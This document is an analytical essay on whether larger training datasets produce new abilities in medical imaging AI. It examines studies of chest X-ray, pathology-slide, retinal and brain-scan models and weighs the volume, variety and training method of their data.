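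The collapsed-lung curve is probably steeper than Ilse and colleagues' curves because the collapsed-lung networks had to learn the task from the images being counted. Ilse and colleagues measured how much additional pretraining helped models that had already learned a lot about X-rays and then received plenty of labelled examples. The two experiments use different scores, so their exponents aren't comparable, but neither experiment shows a sharp jump.

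### Finding diseases without labels

A stronger candidate for a new ability is recognising a disease that nobody has labelled in the training images. *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning* (Tiu, Talius and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that does this, CheXzero, which was built by further training OpenAI's CLIP on 377,110 chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports.

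To check for a disease, CheXzero measures how well an X-ray matches two phrases, such as "atelectasis" (a partly collapsed lung) and "no atelectasis". It turns the two match scores into a probability with the same kind of formula that CLIP uses for captions. Because it checks each disease separately, it can find several in one X-ray. CLIP's usual method would compare the diseases with one another, so a higher probability for one would mean lower probabilities for the others.

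On 500 X-rays from another hospital, CheXzero had an average AUROC of 0.889 for five diseases, compared with 0.931 for the best system trained on labels. On two other measures, its average did not differ significantly from that of three radiologists. Tiu and colleagues also tested it for 57 findings on 39,053 X-rays from another country. Its AUROC was at least 0.9 for six findings and at least 0.7 for 38, but it did poorly on the other 19. For collapsed lungs it scored 0.766, while a network trained on labels from the same collection scored 0.873.

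Tiu and colleagues trained CheXzero on only one amount of data, so they can't show whether the ability appeared at a certain size. They don't expect it to recognise a disease that the radiologists' reports never mention, and they say it may fail if the reports describe a disease without using the name in the prompt. These limits suggest that the ability came from the reports, which described the diseases in words even though the images had no disease labels.

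RAD-DINO supports the same conclusion. Like Fan and colleagues' networks, it learned from images alone and couldn't name what an image showed without further training, even after 3.5 million more X-rays. Adding reports isn't sufficient either. GLoRIA, an earlier model that learned from X-rays and reports, had an AUROC of only 0.534, barely better than guessing, when Tiu and colleagues tested it without labels.

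The amount of data may still have helped. CheXzero began with what CLIP had learned from web pictures, and Tiu and colleagues think hundreds of thousands of reports helped it handle different descriptions of a disease. Testing this would require training the same system on, say, 4,000, 40,000 and 400,000 pairs. Tiu and colleagues also used some labels indirectly when they chose the ten saved versions of the model that scored best on labelled X-rays and averaged their answers.

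*State of the art review of AI in renal imaging* makes the broader claim that pretrained models can often identify abnormalities they were never explicitly trained to detect. Its example is Merlin, a model for abdominal CT scans that recognises dozens of findings without further training. Merlin learned from more than 6 million images, but these also came with radiologists' reports and diagnostic codes. It is therefore another example of learning from descriptions, and the number of images alone can't explain the ability.

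### Five distinct images among 128

The number of images is also a poor guide to how much variety a collection contains. Couch, Arnaout and Arnaout (2024), in *Beyond Size and Class Balance*, measured variety with a method from ecology, where researchers count species but give less weight to similar ones. In its simplest form, for a collection of different images, the measure is:

diversity = sum over all images of 1 / (the image's total similarity to every image, including itself)

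Similarity runs from 0 to 1. Four completely different images have a diversity of 4. If they form two pairs of near-identical images, each image has a total similarity of about 2 and the diversity is about 2. If the images in each pair have a similarity of only 0.5, the diversity is 2.67. By a related measure, a sample of 128 chest X-rays with four different diagnoses had the diversity of about five completely distinct images.

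Couch and colleagues drew 4,599 small training sets from seven medical collections, including one of chest X-rays, and trained the same kind of network on each. The best single predictor of accuracy was a version of the diversity measure that combines the variety within each category, such as a diagnosis. It explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 54% for how evenly the images were divided among the categories and 37% for the number of images. Every calculation also included the images' dimensions and colour and the number of categories, so these account for part of all three figures.

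This result is weaker evidence against volume than it first appears. How much of the variation a factor explains depends on how widely the experimenters vary it. Couch and colleagues used only 64 to 2,048 images, but deliberately made some sets very uneven and others perfectly balanced. A wider range of sizes might have made the number of images a better predictor. The best pair of measures combined size and diversity and explained 79% of the variation, so size added information that diversity didn't capture. These are also correlations, so they don't prove that choosing images to raise the diversity score would improve a network by the same amount.

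Bogdan Obreja and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands varied the amount of training data for a model that estimates whether a lung nodule, a small spot on a CT scan, is malignant. The full set contained 16,077 nodules from an American screening trial, and the test scans came from a Danish one. According to *Model Predicts Lung Nodule Risk with Fewer Data*, a 2026 article from the Radiological Society of North America, the model did just as well with 80% of the training data as with all of it. With 20%, or about 3,200 nodules, it still did nearly as well as 11 clinicians.

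The first comparison reveals little about larger collections, because going from 80% to 100% adds only a quarter more data. If a model's error followed a power law with an exponent of 0.3, that increase would remove about 6% of the reducible error, which a small test could easily miss. *Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules* describes an earlier algorithm trained on the same number of nodules from the same American trial. Its Danish scans contained 883 nodules, only 65 of them malignant. The result with 20% is more informative, because it shows that a useful model needed far fewer nodules than the 10,000 or more that developers commonly use.

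Variety may be part of the reason. The biostatistician Kellie Archer, who wrote a commentary on the work, notes that the training scans came from 33 sites and 22 scanners. She thinks the model has reached the lowest error its data allow, which corresponds to E in the scaling laws, but warns that other models may behave differently. Colin Jacobs, the senior author, expects little further improvement from adding common cases, a levelling-off that researchers have also seen with slides of cancer tissue. But he thinks unusual nodules, such as those in the airways, would still help. Archer and Jacobs could both be right if the Danish test contains few such nodules, because a model can reach its limit on common cases and still have much to learn about rare ones.

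## Cancer tissue slides, from 248 patients to millions of slides

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining a thin, stained slice of tissue under a microscope. In his breast cancer example, Cukier says that Stanford researchers gave a program thousands of biopsy samples along with the patients' survival times, and that it found the eleven traits that best predict a severe cancer, when only eight had been described in the medical literature. He counts this as a scientific discovery, and therefore as evidence that more data brings something new as well as better accuracy.

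*Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival* (Beck, Sangoi and colleagues, 2011) describes a survival model built from 248 patients at the Netherlands Cancer Institute and tested on patients from Vancouver General Hospital. The Vancouver group had 328 patients, or 286 after the researchers excluded those whose images they had used to build another part of the program. Most patients contributed more than one image, but there were still only 1,286 images in total.

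### Eleven features out of 6,642

Breast cancer grading has changed little since the 1920s. A pathologist scores three features of the epithelial cells, which form the tumour: how much they still form tubes, how abnormal their nuclei look, and how many are dividing. The Stanford program, C-Path, took 6,642 measurements from each image. It divided the image into small patches of fairly uniform appearance, found the nuclei, and sorted the patches into epithelium and stroma, the connective tissue around the tumour cells. It then measured sizes, shapes, colours and textures in each tissue, and relationships such as the average distance from an epithelial nucleus to a stromal one.

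A regression combined these numbers, averaged over each patient's images, into a risk:

chance of death within five years = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₆₆₄₂x₆₆₄₂

Each x is a measurement and each w is its weight. There were 27 measurements for every patient, so an ordinary regression could have found weights that fitted all 248 patients by chance and failed on anyone else. Beck and colleagues therefore chose the weights that minimised:

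prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + … + |w₆₆₄₂|)

The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Most weights end up at exactly zero, which leaves only the most useful measurements. To see which of these were stable, the researchers refitted the model on random resamples of the patients. Eleven measurements kept weights reliably away from zero, of which eight described the epithelium and three the stroma.

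Among the Vancouver patients, 78% of those the model classified as low-risk were alive and still in the study five years after the start, compared with 62% of those it classified as high-risk. The difference was statistically significant (P = 0.001), and a weaker link with survival remained after the researchers allowed for age, tumour size, spread to the lymph nodes and other known factors (P = 0.039). A pathologist's grades of the Dutch patients' images had no significant link with survival. This comparison puts the pathologist at a disadvantage, because each image showed a piece of tissue only 0.6 millimetres wide.

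Cukier's count of eight known traits and three unknown ones oversimplifies the findings. Pathologists already graded the cells that the eight epithelial measurements describe, but they did not use those measurements. One of them is how much the maximum blue value varies among abnormal nuclei. Across all eleven traits, the strongest correlation with any of the three standard grading features was 0.33. The three stromal traits were not all new, either. One reflects inflammation, which earlier research had linked to breast cancer progression. Another measures whether the stroma forms large separate areas, as in a healthy breast, or mixes with thin cords of tumour cells. The last concerns the border between long and round stromal nuclei, and Beck and colleagues could not explain its biology.

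The stromal traits carried information that standard grading ignores. A model with only those three traits predicted survival in Vancouver about as well as the full model did, and better than a model with the eight epithelial ones. But the novelty came from measuring more in each image. Beck and colleagues did not vary the number of patients, so we can't tell from their study whether they would have found the same traits with 100 patients. The researchers had also designed the thousands of measurements, and a pathologist had labelled examples of the two tissues, although Cukier says nobody told the computer what to analyze.

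### Fifty-one images from the second hospital

Beck and colleagues did vary the training data in one part of the study. They trained the classifier that separates epithelium from stroma on 158 hand-labelled images, 107 from the Netherlands and 51 from Vancouver. When they repeated the whole analysis with only the 107 Dutch images, the survival model's predictions for the Vancouver patients were no longer statistically significant.

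The association must have weakened by at least 40% to lose significance, because a P-value of 0.001 corresponds to a z-score of about 3.3 and the usual cut-off of 0.05 to about 2. Beck and colleagues conclude that the classifier needs a fairly large and varied set of images. Their comparison can't separate the effects of size and variety, and the additional images also came from the hospital where they tested the model. Fifty-one more images from the Netherlands instead might have made little difference. In line with this, the researchers suggest that each new hospital should label 50 to 60 of its own images, which takes a pathologist about an hour.

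The amount of tissue per patient mattered too. The model's prediction was strongly linked to survival among Vancouver patients with two or more images, but not among those with one (P = 0.50). When a patient had two images, the model put both in the same risk group only 69% of the time. Beck and colleagues wanted the program tested on whole slides, and on patients from more hospitals, before doctors used it.

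### Slides by the million

Whole slides have since become the standard material, and developers no longer design the measurements by hand. A scanned slide can contain billions of pixels, so developers cut it into small square tiles and train a network on those. The most common method, DINOv2, needs no labels. It gives two copies of a network different views of the same tile, some with parts hidden. One copy, the student, learns to match the output of the other, the teacher, whose internal numbers are a running average of the student's. The finished network turns each tile into a list of numbers called an embedding, and developers usually train a small classifier on the embeddings for each medical task, as with the chest X-ray models.

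The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* describes models trained on increasingly large collections of slides. CTransPath and REMEDIS, from 2022 and 2023, were each trained on about 30,000 slides. UNI was trained on 100,000 slides covering 20 tissue types and did better than both on average across 34 tasks, though it only equalled REMEDIS at outlining regions of tissue. Virchow was then trained on 1.5 million slides from 119,000 patients. It beat UNI and CTransPath at detecting cancer across many organs, and was competitive with specialised commercial products at finding prostate cancer, invasive breast cancer and breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Its lead at predicting biomarkers, which are molecular traits of a tumour, was not significant.

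The network grew along with the collection each time, so the gains across this succession can't be attributed to data alone. Virchow's successor, Virchow2, was trained on 3.1 million slides and did better again, but its developers had also changed how they altered tiles during training. The radiology experiment at Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, by contrast, used the same two networks at all five collection sizes.

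Virchow's developers also presented it as a detector of rare cancers, where a huge collection should help most. If a cancer accounts for one slide in 20,000, a collection of 12,000 slides has a better than even chance of containing no example, while one of 3.1 million would contain about 155. A network may still recognise a cancer that was missing from its training data, because tumours share features such as misshapen nuclei. Other kinds of information can also make up for a smaller collection. A model called THREADS was trained on 47,000 slides paired with genetic data from the same samples. It outperformed PRISM, which was trained on 590,000 slides, on cancer tasks that included predicting rare events.

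### Nearly the same score from 12,000 slides

The strongest challenge to the million-slide collections comes from Karasikov, van Doorn and colleagues (2025), in *Training state-of-the-art pathology foundation models with orders of magnitude less data*. They trained one model, Midnight-12k, on 12,000 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection covering 32 types of cancer, and another, Midnight-92k, on those slides plus 80,000 more from the Netherlands Cancer Institute. They compared both with published models on 13 scores, mostly accuracies, each with a perfect score of 1.

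| Model | Slides | Average of 13 scores | Finding tumour after 20 labelled tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on ordinary photographs | 0 | 0.674 | 0.721 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 0.763 | 0.803 |
| Midnight-92k | 92,000 | 0.767 | 0.882 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.749 | 0.833 |
| UNI-2 | 350,000 | 0.776 | 0.885 |
| H-optimus-0 | 500,000 | 0.755 | 0.831 |
| Hibou-L | 1.1 million | 0.751 | 0.825 |
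| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.766 | 0.835 |

Midnight-12k's average score was within 0.003 of Virchow2's, although Virchow2 was trained on 258 times as many slides. Among the pathology models in the table, the average score has almost no relation to the number of training slides.

The two Midnight models isolate the effect of more slides better than the rest of the table. They have the same design, with 1.1 billion parameters, and both trained on 384 million tiles, so the model with more slides did not train for longer. Nearly eight times as many slides raised the average by only 0.004. All of that gain came from the task in the last column, in which a classifier is trained on just ten tiles with tumour and ten without before sorting new ones. Without that task, the model with more slides has a slightly lower average than the other, 0.758 compared with 0.760.

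On the 20-tile task, the additional slides removed 40% of the errors. If this held more widely, a larger collection would be most valuable to a hospital with few labelled examples, as with a rare cancer. But Virchow2 scored only 0.835 on the same task, so the number of slides can't fully explain the result. The test tiles and the 80,000 added slides all come from Dutch hospitals, and some of the gain may come from that similarity.

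Karasikov and colleagues trained the same large network on a tenth of the 12,000 TCGA slides, and it performed far worse. On the full version of the tumour-finding task, the error was about 10% with roughly 1,000 slides, 6.9% with 12,000 and 5.2% with 92,000. Each tenfold increase in slides removed a little under a third of the errors, consistent with a power law and with no sign of a jump. These are only three points on one task, and the network trained on the smallest collection was trained for only half as long.

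The number of slides also doesn't show how much material each one contains. Midnight-12k drew an average of 32,000 tiles from each slide. In another run, Karasikov and colleagues limited the network to 100 million different tiles from the TCGA slides, about as many as UNI had from eight times as many slides. It scored 0.757, slightly above UNI's 0.749. The networks differ in size and training, so this doesn't prove that slides are interchangeable.

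### Tests, training methods or data

*Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* reports that several pathology studies found that performance levels off as slide collections and models grow. The review offers three possible explanations: the tests may be too narrow, the training methods may suit ordinary photographs better than tissue, or the additional slides may be too similar to those developers already had.

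There is good evidence that the tests are part of the problem. Eleven of the 13 scores in Karasikov and colleagues' comparison concern the breast, bowel or prostate, which are common sites of cancer that small collections cover well. One task, sorting tiles of bowel tissue, is nearly solved. The pathology models in the table scored between 0.954 and 0.970, and a network trained on ordinary photographs scored 0.943. On another bowel task, the network trained on photographs beat every pathology model except Virchow2, so neither task is much use for measuring the value of more slides.

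*DaX* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 161 tasks from 44 public datasets, including diagnosis, genetic mutations, response to treatment and survival. Models trained on more slides generally had better average results. An earlier benchmark by Campanella and others had found no strong link between performance and the size of the training collection. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to their wider range of tasks.

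Zhao and colleagues found this trend by comparing finished models, however, and models trained on similar numbers of slides differed widely in performance. The trend may also partly reflect larger networks. Their own model, DaX, had the highest average of all after training on about 105,000 slides, a thirtieth as many as Virchow2. They designed it to handle a continuous range of magnifications, much as a pathologist moves between viewing the whole tissue and viewing single cells.

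The effect of the training method is easier to isolate. Karasikov and colleagues tried several changes on a smaller network. Replacing the term in the training formula that keeps the embeddings of different tiles from bunching together raised the average on one group of tests from 0.704 to 0.754. Adding the 80,000 Dutch slides to the final recipe raised the average from 0.753 to 0.759, and adding 25,000 slides from GTEx, another public collection, lowered it to 0.750. Phikon, an older model also trained on TCGA slides, averaged 0.724 on the 13 scores, well below Midnight-12k, but Phikon's network is much smaller.

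These results suggest that most developers could have trained better models on the slides they already had. Karasikov and colleagues agree, but they say that small collections are not always enough, and they expect better methods to help most on very large collections. If they are right, the training recipes of the early 2020s caused the plateau, and better recipes could raise it, much as Kim and colleagues raised the limit they had found for a fixed stock of text by improving their recipe. Using the Midnight recipe on 3 million slides would test this directly, but nobody has done so yet.

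The case for better-chosen data rests on weaker comparisons. The review's main examples are RudolfV, which matched Virchow with about a tenth of the slides, and Atlas, which beat Virchow2 by 1.1 percentage points across 21 public tests. Atlas's training slides cover 70 tissue types and several scanners, stains and magnifications. But 1.2 million slides is still a large dataset, and both models differ from their rivals in method as well as in the variety of their data. The finding that the GTEx slides didn't help is stronger evidence, because the method stayed the same in that comparison.

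Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, examined what the networks represent instead of testing them on medical tasks. They used tissue sections on which a laboratory had recorded where each gene was active, which shows where 52 cell types are. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split each model's embeddings into many separate features without labels. They then checked whether one group of features was active where a given cell type was present and inactive elsewhere.

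All eight pathology models outscored all three networks trained on ordinary photographs, with 0.299 to 0.371 against 0.214 to 0.232. The six best pathology models scored within 0.017 of each other, although they were trained on collections ranging from UNI's 100,000 slides to Virchow2's 3.1 million. The two lowest-scoring models, Phikon-v2 and CHIEF, had the smallest collections, at about 60,000 slides each. These results would fit a curve that rises and then flattens around 100,000 slides, but CHIEF also uses an older training method and a different magnification.

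The test shows what a network has come to represent, so it comes closer than an accuracy score to detecting a *change of method*. The clearest case is the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas, which form small scattered islands. On average, the best-matching features in the pathology models had a correlation of 0.57 with the location of these cells, compared with 0.09 for the photograph networks. Training on tissue therefore produced a representation that training on photographs did not. This is an effect of the kind of image, and the comparison doesn't show how many slides are needed to produce it. None of the models had a feature matching mast cells, a type of immune cell, even with millions of slides.

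### Matching tissue from different hospitals

Slides also differ for reasons unrelated to disease. Laboratories cut tissue to different thicknesses, stain it in slightly different colours and use different scanners. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models can recognise similar tissue despite these differences. Each question has three tiles: a reference, a tile of the same kind of tissue from a different hospital, and a tile of a different kind of tissue from the reference's hospital. The model should judge the tile with the same kind of tissue to be more similar to the reference. Guessing scores 50%, and a model that relies mainly on signs of which hospital made the slide will score lower.

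| Model | Slides | Lymph nodes | Lung | Breast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 12,000 in the public version | 64% | 36% | 48% |
| UNI-2 | 350,000 | 61% | 31% | 56% |
| H-optimus-0 | 500,000 | 40% | 18% | 45% |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 63% | 44% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (general-purpose) | not a pathology model | 73% | 56% | 58% |

The pathology models can tell these tissues apart when the tiles come from the same source. On a set of breast cancers, Virchow2 chose correctly 73.5% of the time when all three tiles came from one slide, but only 46% of the time when the matching tile came from another slide. A hospital that used such a model to search for similar cases might therefore get slides with the same stain instead of the same disease.

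Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on more tiles did no better at matching across sources, and suspect that the training method is the cause. Five pathology models are too few to establish that more tiles don't help. Virchow2, which was trained on by far the most slides in the table, was the best of the pathology models on lung and breast and nearly the best on lymph nodes, so a modest benefit from more data is quite possible. But H-optimus-0 was trained on 500,000 slides and did worst on all three tissues, so more slides do not reliably solve the problem.

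The suspicion about training is plausible because DINOv2 rewards a network for giving similar outputs to two views of the same tile. Both views share the stain and the scanner, so the network can use these as clues to match them unless the developers alter them. Many developers vary the colours artificially, but differences in thickness and focus are harder to imitate. Adding a million slides, each with its own stain, leaves the same clues available.

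Zhang and colleagues' comparison of pathology models with general-purpose language models that accept images favoured the language models. They measured the pathology models by the plain distance between embeddings, in which a difference in colour counts as much as a difference in cells. A classifier trained on those embeddings could learn to give colour less weight. The language models received written instructions to concentrate on cells and tissue structure and to ignore staining. Gemini 3 Flash scored 66.8% on lymph nodes when asked only to pick the more similar tile, and 70.5% with the instructions. The language models were not reliable either, as all six scored below 50% on one set of breast cancers where the matching tile came from another slide.

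## Predicting what doctors cannot see from retinal photographs and brain scans

Pathologists and radiologists can already do most of what slide and X-ray models do, so a task that no human reader can perform looks like a better candidate for a new capability. In 2017, researchers at Google reported that a network could identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the inside of the eye, which eye specialists can't do. The network was trained on nearly 1.8 million photographs, but the result alone doesn't show that it needed that many. The same group had already measured how much data a network needs to detect an eye disease that doctors can see.

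### A plateau at 60,000 photographs

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Screening programmes photograph the retina, and a trained reader looks for signs of this damage, known as diabetic retinopathy. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues built a network to do the same, using 128,175 photographs graded by 54 ophthalmologists and trainees. Each photograph received three to seven grades.

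The network had AUROCs of 0.991 and 0.990 on two separate test sets. At a setting meant for screening, it caught 97.5% of the cases in the first set that needed a referral and correctly cleared 93.4% of the other photographs.

The researchers then trained new networks on random samples of 208 to 103,698 photographs, with each larger sample containing all the smaller ones. They set every network to catch 97% of the cases and measured how many of the other photographs it cleared. Performance levelled off at about 60,000 photographs, of which about 17,000 showed disease that needed a referral.

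This is a good test of data volume because the network design and the test photographs stayed the same. But the plateau is less certain than it looks. Going from 60,000 photographs to 103,698 is less than one doubling, and Gulshan and colleagues plotted their results on a linear axis. Even Banko and Brill's steadily rising curve seemed to flatten on that kind of axis. If the error followed a power law with an exponent of 0.3, the last 44,000 photographs would cut the reducible error by only about 15%.

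Errors in the doctors' grades can also hide progress. In the first test set, all eight ophthalmologists agreed on only a fifth of the photographs that the majority judged to need a referral. Measured performance fell by 36% when the researchers compared it against one grade per photograph instead of an average of 4.5 grades. Adding grades to the training photographs made no difference. The researchers thought photographs from new clinics might still improve performance.

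### Age, sex and heart risk

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, a 2017 preprint of a paper published in 2018, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues used the same network design with 1,779,020 photographs from 284,335 patients. Most of the photographs came from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease, and the rest from UK Biobank, a large British health study.

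Gulshan's network also learned from different labels than Poplin's. Its labels were doctors' readings of the photographs, while Poplin's were facts about each patient, such as age and blood pressure. These facts don't depend on what a doctor can see in the eye, so a network trained on them can learn signs that no doctor has noticed. Gulshan's network could have trained on ten times as many graded photographs without learning to predict sex, because its labels didn't include sex.

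The table gives results for 12,026 UK Biobank patients whose photographs the network had not seen. For age, blood pressure and body mass index, the last column gives the error from predicting the average value for every patient.

| Prediction | Network | Without the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUROC) | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Current smoker (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Age (average error) | 3.3 years | 7.1 years |
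| Systolic blood pressure (average error) | 11.4 mmHg | 14.6 mmHg |
| Body mass index (average error) | 3.3 | 3.6 |

The network predicted sex and age very well, but it predicted body mass index only slightly better than guessing the average would. The researchers also trained a network to predict which patients would have a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, within five years. It had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, a standard European risk calculator. Only 150 patients in the test group had such an event, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.74. Age alone gave an AUROC of 0.66, so much of the network's success may come from estimating age from the photograph.

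Poplin and colleagues made attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. Ophthalmologists examined 100 maps for each prediction without knowing what was being predicted. The maps for age, smoking and systolic blood pressure mostly highlighted blood vessels, and those for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The maps for body mass index highlighted no particular region. All the maps came from separate, less powerful networks, so they are only indirect evidence about the best ones. They also don't identify which features within a highlighted area influenced the prediction.

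### Sex from 1,746 photographs

Berk, Ozturan and colleagues in Vancouver tested whether predicting sex from retinal photographs needs a huge collection (*Learning from few examples*, 2022). They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on 1,746 retinal photographs from one hospital. Averaging the outputs of ten such networks gave an AUROC of 0.72.

Berk and colleagues describe this as a 25% drop in performance with nearly 1,000 times less data. Measured from 0.5, the score for guessing, the drop is just over half. Given a random man and a random woman, the Vancouver networks put them in the wrong order 28% of the time, compared with 3% for Poplin's. But the Vancouver networks still did clearly better than chance, so the ability doesn't require hundreds of thousands of patients.

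Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, reached 0.78 with 3,306 photographs, partly by flipping every right eye to look like a left one. They compared their result with earlier ones, including a score of 0.93 that Korot and others had obtained with 173,819 photographs, and found that AUROC rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of photographs. A power law through the smallest and largest results also comes close to the two in between:

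share of pairs in the wrong order = 28% × (1,746 / n)^0.32

| Training photographs (n) | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,746 | 0.72 | 28% | 28% |
| 3,306 | 0.78 | 22% | 23% |
| 173,819 | 0.93 | 7% | 6% |
| 1,779,020 | 0.97 | 3% | 3% |

The close fit is partly luck, because the four teams used different networks and patients. Delavari's network scored only 0.68 on test photographs from a second, more varied collection. There are also no results between 3,306 and 173,819 photographs, so a sharp jump could have occurred in that range, though nothing in these results suggests one.

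The formula, extended to smaller datasets, falls to 50% at about 300 photographs, which is no better than guessing. If the trend holds that far, a team with 300 photographs would probably have concluded that the retina shows no sign of a person's sex.

The Vancouver networks did much worse on photographs from elsewhere. On a public collection from many Chinese hospitals and several makes of camera, their AUROC was 0.56 to 0.58. Networks trained on that collection scored about 0.62 on their own test photographs, lower than the Vancouver networks had on theirs, but fell only to about 0.59 on the Vancouver photographs. Berk and colleagues think the mixture of cameras made the task harder to learn but the networks more robust. Poplin's network scored 0.97 on both of its test groups, but it had trained on photographs from both sources, so this doesn't show how well it would do at an unfamiliar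 hospital.

The small network also helped to identify differences between men's and women's eyes. Delavari and colleagues used images showing what influenced the network to choose 14 measurements, such as the number of branches in the blood vessels. Nine differed between men and women in 100 new photographs, and five of those differed again in another 400. Men had more vessel branches, for example, and a darker area around the optic disc.

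The differences are slight, which may be why doctors had never noticed them. If the number of branches follows a bell curve, the average man has more branches than about 61% of women. A small dataset was enough to produce a discovery, as with the breast cancer program that Cukier described, and in this case the researchers confirmed it on separate images.

### RETFound and its smaller rivals

Sex is easy to record for every patient, but labels for future illness are scarce. Foundation models may help by learning from unlabelled images first. *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* (Zhou, Chia and colleagues, 2023) introduced two versions of RETFound, one trained on 904,170 retinal photographs and the other on 736,442 OCT scans, which show the retina's layers in cross-section. In pretraining, each version learned to fill in hidden parts of an image.

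The researchers then used labelled examples to adapt RETFound to particular tasks. From retinal photographs, it predicted illness over the next three years with an AUROC of 0.79 for heart failure, 0.75 for stroke, 0.74 for heart attack and 0.67 for Parkinson's disease. These are useful signals, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that overall performance was limited. RETFound did better than networks of the same design that had learned only from ordinary photographs. For heart failure, it outperformed them with only 10% of the labelled examples. The comparison shows that pretraining on retinal images helps, but not how many images RETFound needed.

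According to the review *Foundation Models in Diagnosis of Ophthalmic Diseases*, larger models or better data strengthen foundation models' "emergent capabilities", their ability to perform tasks that nobody explicitly intended during training. RETFound's predictions of heart failure don't quite fit this definition, because the model needed labelled examples of heart failure to make them.

Later models did as well as RETFound with far fewer retinal images. Engelmann and Bernabeu (2024), in *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data*, trained RETFound-Green on 75,000 public photographs, a twelfth as many as RETFound used. They estimate that training cost less than $100, compared with about $10,000 for RETFound. They compared both models with DERETFound, which was trained on about 150,000 real photographs and more than a million synthetic ones. In 119 comparisons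 on data from Brazil, India and China, RETFound-Green performed clearly best in 68, DERETFound in 21 and RETFound in 13.

These counts exaggerate the differences. Engelmann and Bernabeu tested significance by comparing the models' scores on 100 random resamples of the same test images, so even a tiny difference can count as a win if it appears consistently. RETFound-Green also used a new training method, in which the network reconstructs abstract features of an image instead of its pixels. The comparison therefore shows that a better method can make up for fewer images, but not that extra images are useless. The same applies to a model from Yu and Zhou (2024), which beat RETFound on eight public datasets after training on about 180,000 images, but also learned from experts' annotations.

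*When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2025) compared RETFound with networks about a tenth its size that had learned only from ordinary photographs. It adapted every model to four tasks in the same way. For swelling of the central retina caused by diabetes, the best small network was 99.2% accurate and RETFound was 99.1% accurate. For distinguishing eight categories of OCT scan, the figures were 98.0% and 97.3%. RETFound was the most accurate only at grading the severity of diabetic retinopathy, with 71.2%.

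The differences on the first two tasks are too small to mean much, especially since Isztl and colleagues reported each model's best score during training. RETFound's success with retinopathy is consistent with its pretraining data, since about 90% of the photographs came from patients with diabetes at a London hospital. Engelmann and Bernabeu also found that it did relatively better on retinopathy. The small networks did need pretraining, since networks that started from random values were 5 to 18 percentage points less accurate on average. But pretraining on about a million pictures of dogs, cars and other everyday things was enough for most of these tasks.

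Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Quest to build the first medical AI foundation model* describes a planned successor to RETFound that will use more than 100 million retinal photographs from over 65 countries. Both the volume and the diversity of the data will increase greatly, so comparing only the finished model with RETFound won't show which change helped.

### Simple and complex models of the brain

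Another hope about large datasets is that they will let complex models find patterns that simple ones can't represent. Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images*, predicting people's age and sex from brain scans while increasing the number of people in the training set. Their simplest models were linear, which means they multiply each measurement by a weight and add up the results. Their deep networks could also learn how measurements combine, for example that one matters only when another is high.

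The linear models were still improving as the number of people approached 10,000, but the more complex models did no better than the linear ones with any number of people. The complex models did do better on two standard sets of small pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of clothes. Schulz and colleagues concluded that complex patterns in brain scans remained largely out of reach for the methods they tried.

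*Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks* reports a very different result for predicting sex, also from UK Biobank scans. The simple model in the table is an elastic net, a linear model that penalises large weights. SFCN, a network designed for brain scans, is smaller than ResNet-50.

| People in training set | Simple model | ResNet-50 | SFCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.0% | 86.2% | 90.7% |
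| 1,036 | 86.2% | 95.1% | 97.7% |
| 4,662 | 87.8% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| 9,841 | 88.4% | 98.4% | 99.5% |

SFCN made a little over half as many mistakes as the simple model when trained on 100 people, and less than a twentieth as many when trained on 9,841. The gap widened as data grew, but the networks were ahead from the start. They also received whole scans, while the simple model received a list of summary measurements, so some of their advantage may come from details that the summaries leave out rather than from their ability to learn complex patterns. All three models improved gradually, and SFCN could tell men's brains from women's nine times out of ten after training on only 100 people.

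### Why larger Alzheimer's studies report worse accuracy

Predicting Alzheimer's disease early would be much more useful than predicting sex, since treatment is most likely to work before the damage is severe. Researchers have therefore scanned large groups of older people at risk. But Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) found in *Machine learning for medical imaging* that larger studies tend to report lower accuracy than smaller ones.

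Other reviews have also found that reported accuracy falls as studies get larger. *Brain disease research based on functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, which covers scans of brain activity, found this in studies of Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia. *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders* (Schnack and Kahn, 2016) found that small schizophrenia studies can report accuracy of 90% or more, but that the best results fall below 70% in studies with more than about 150 people per group.

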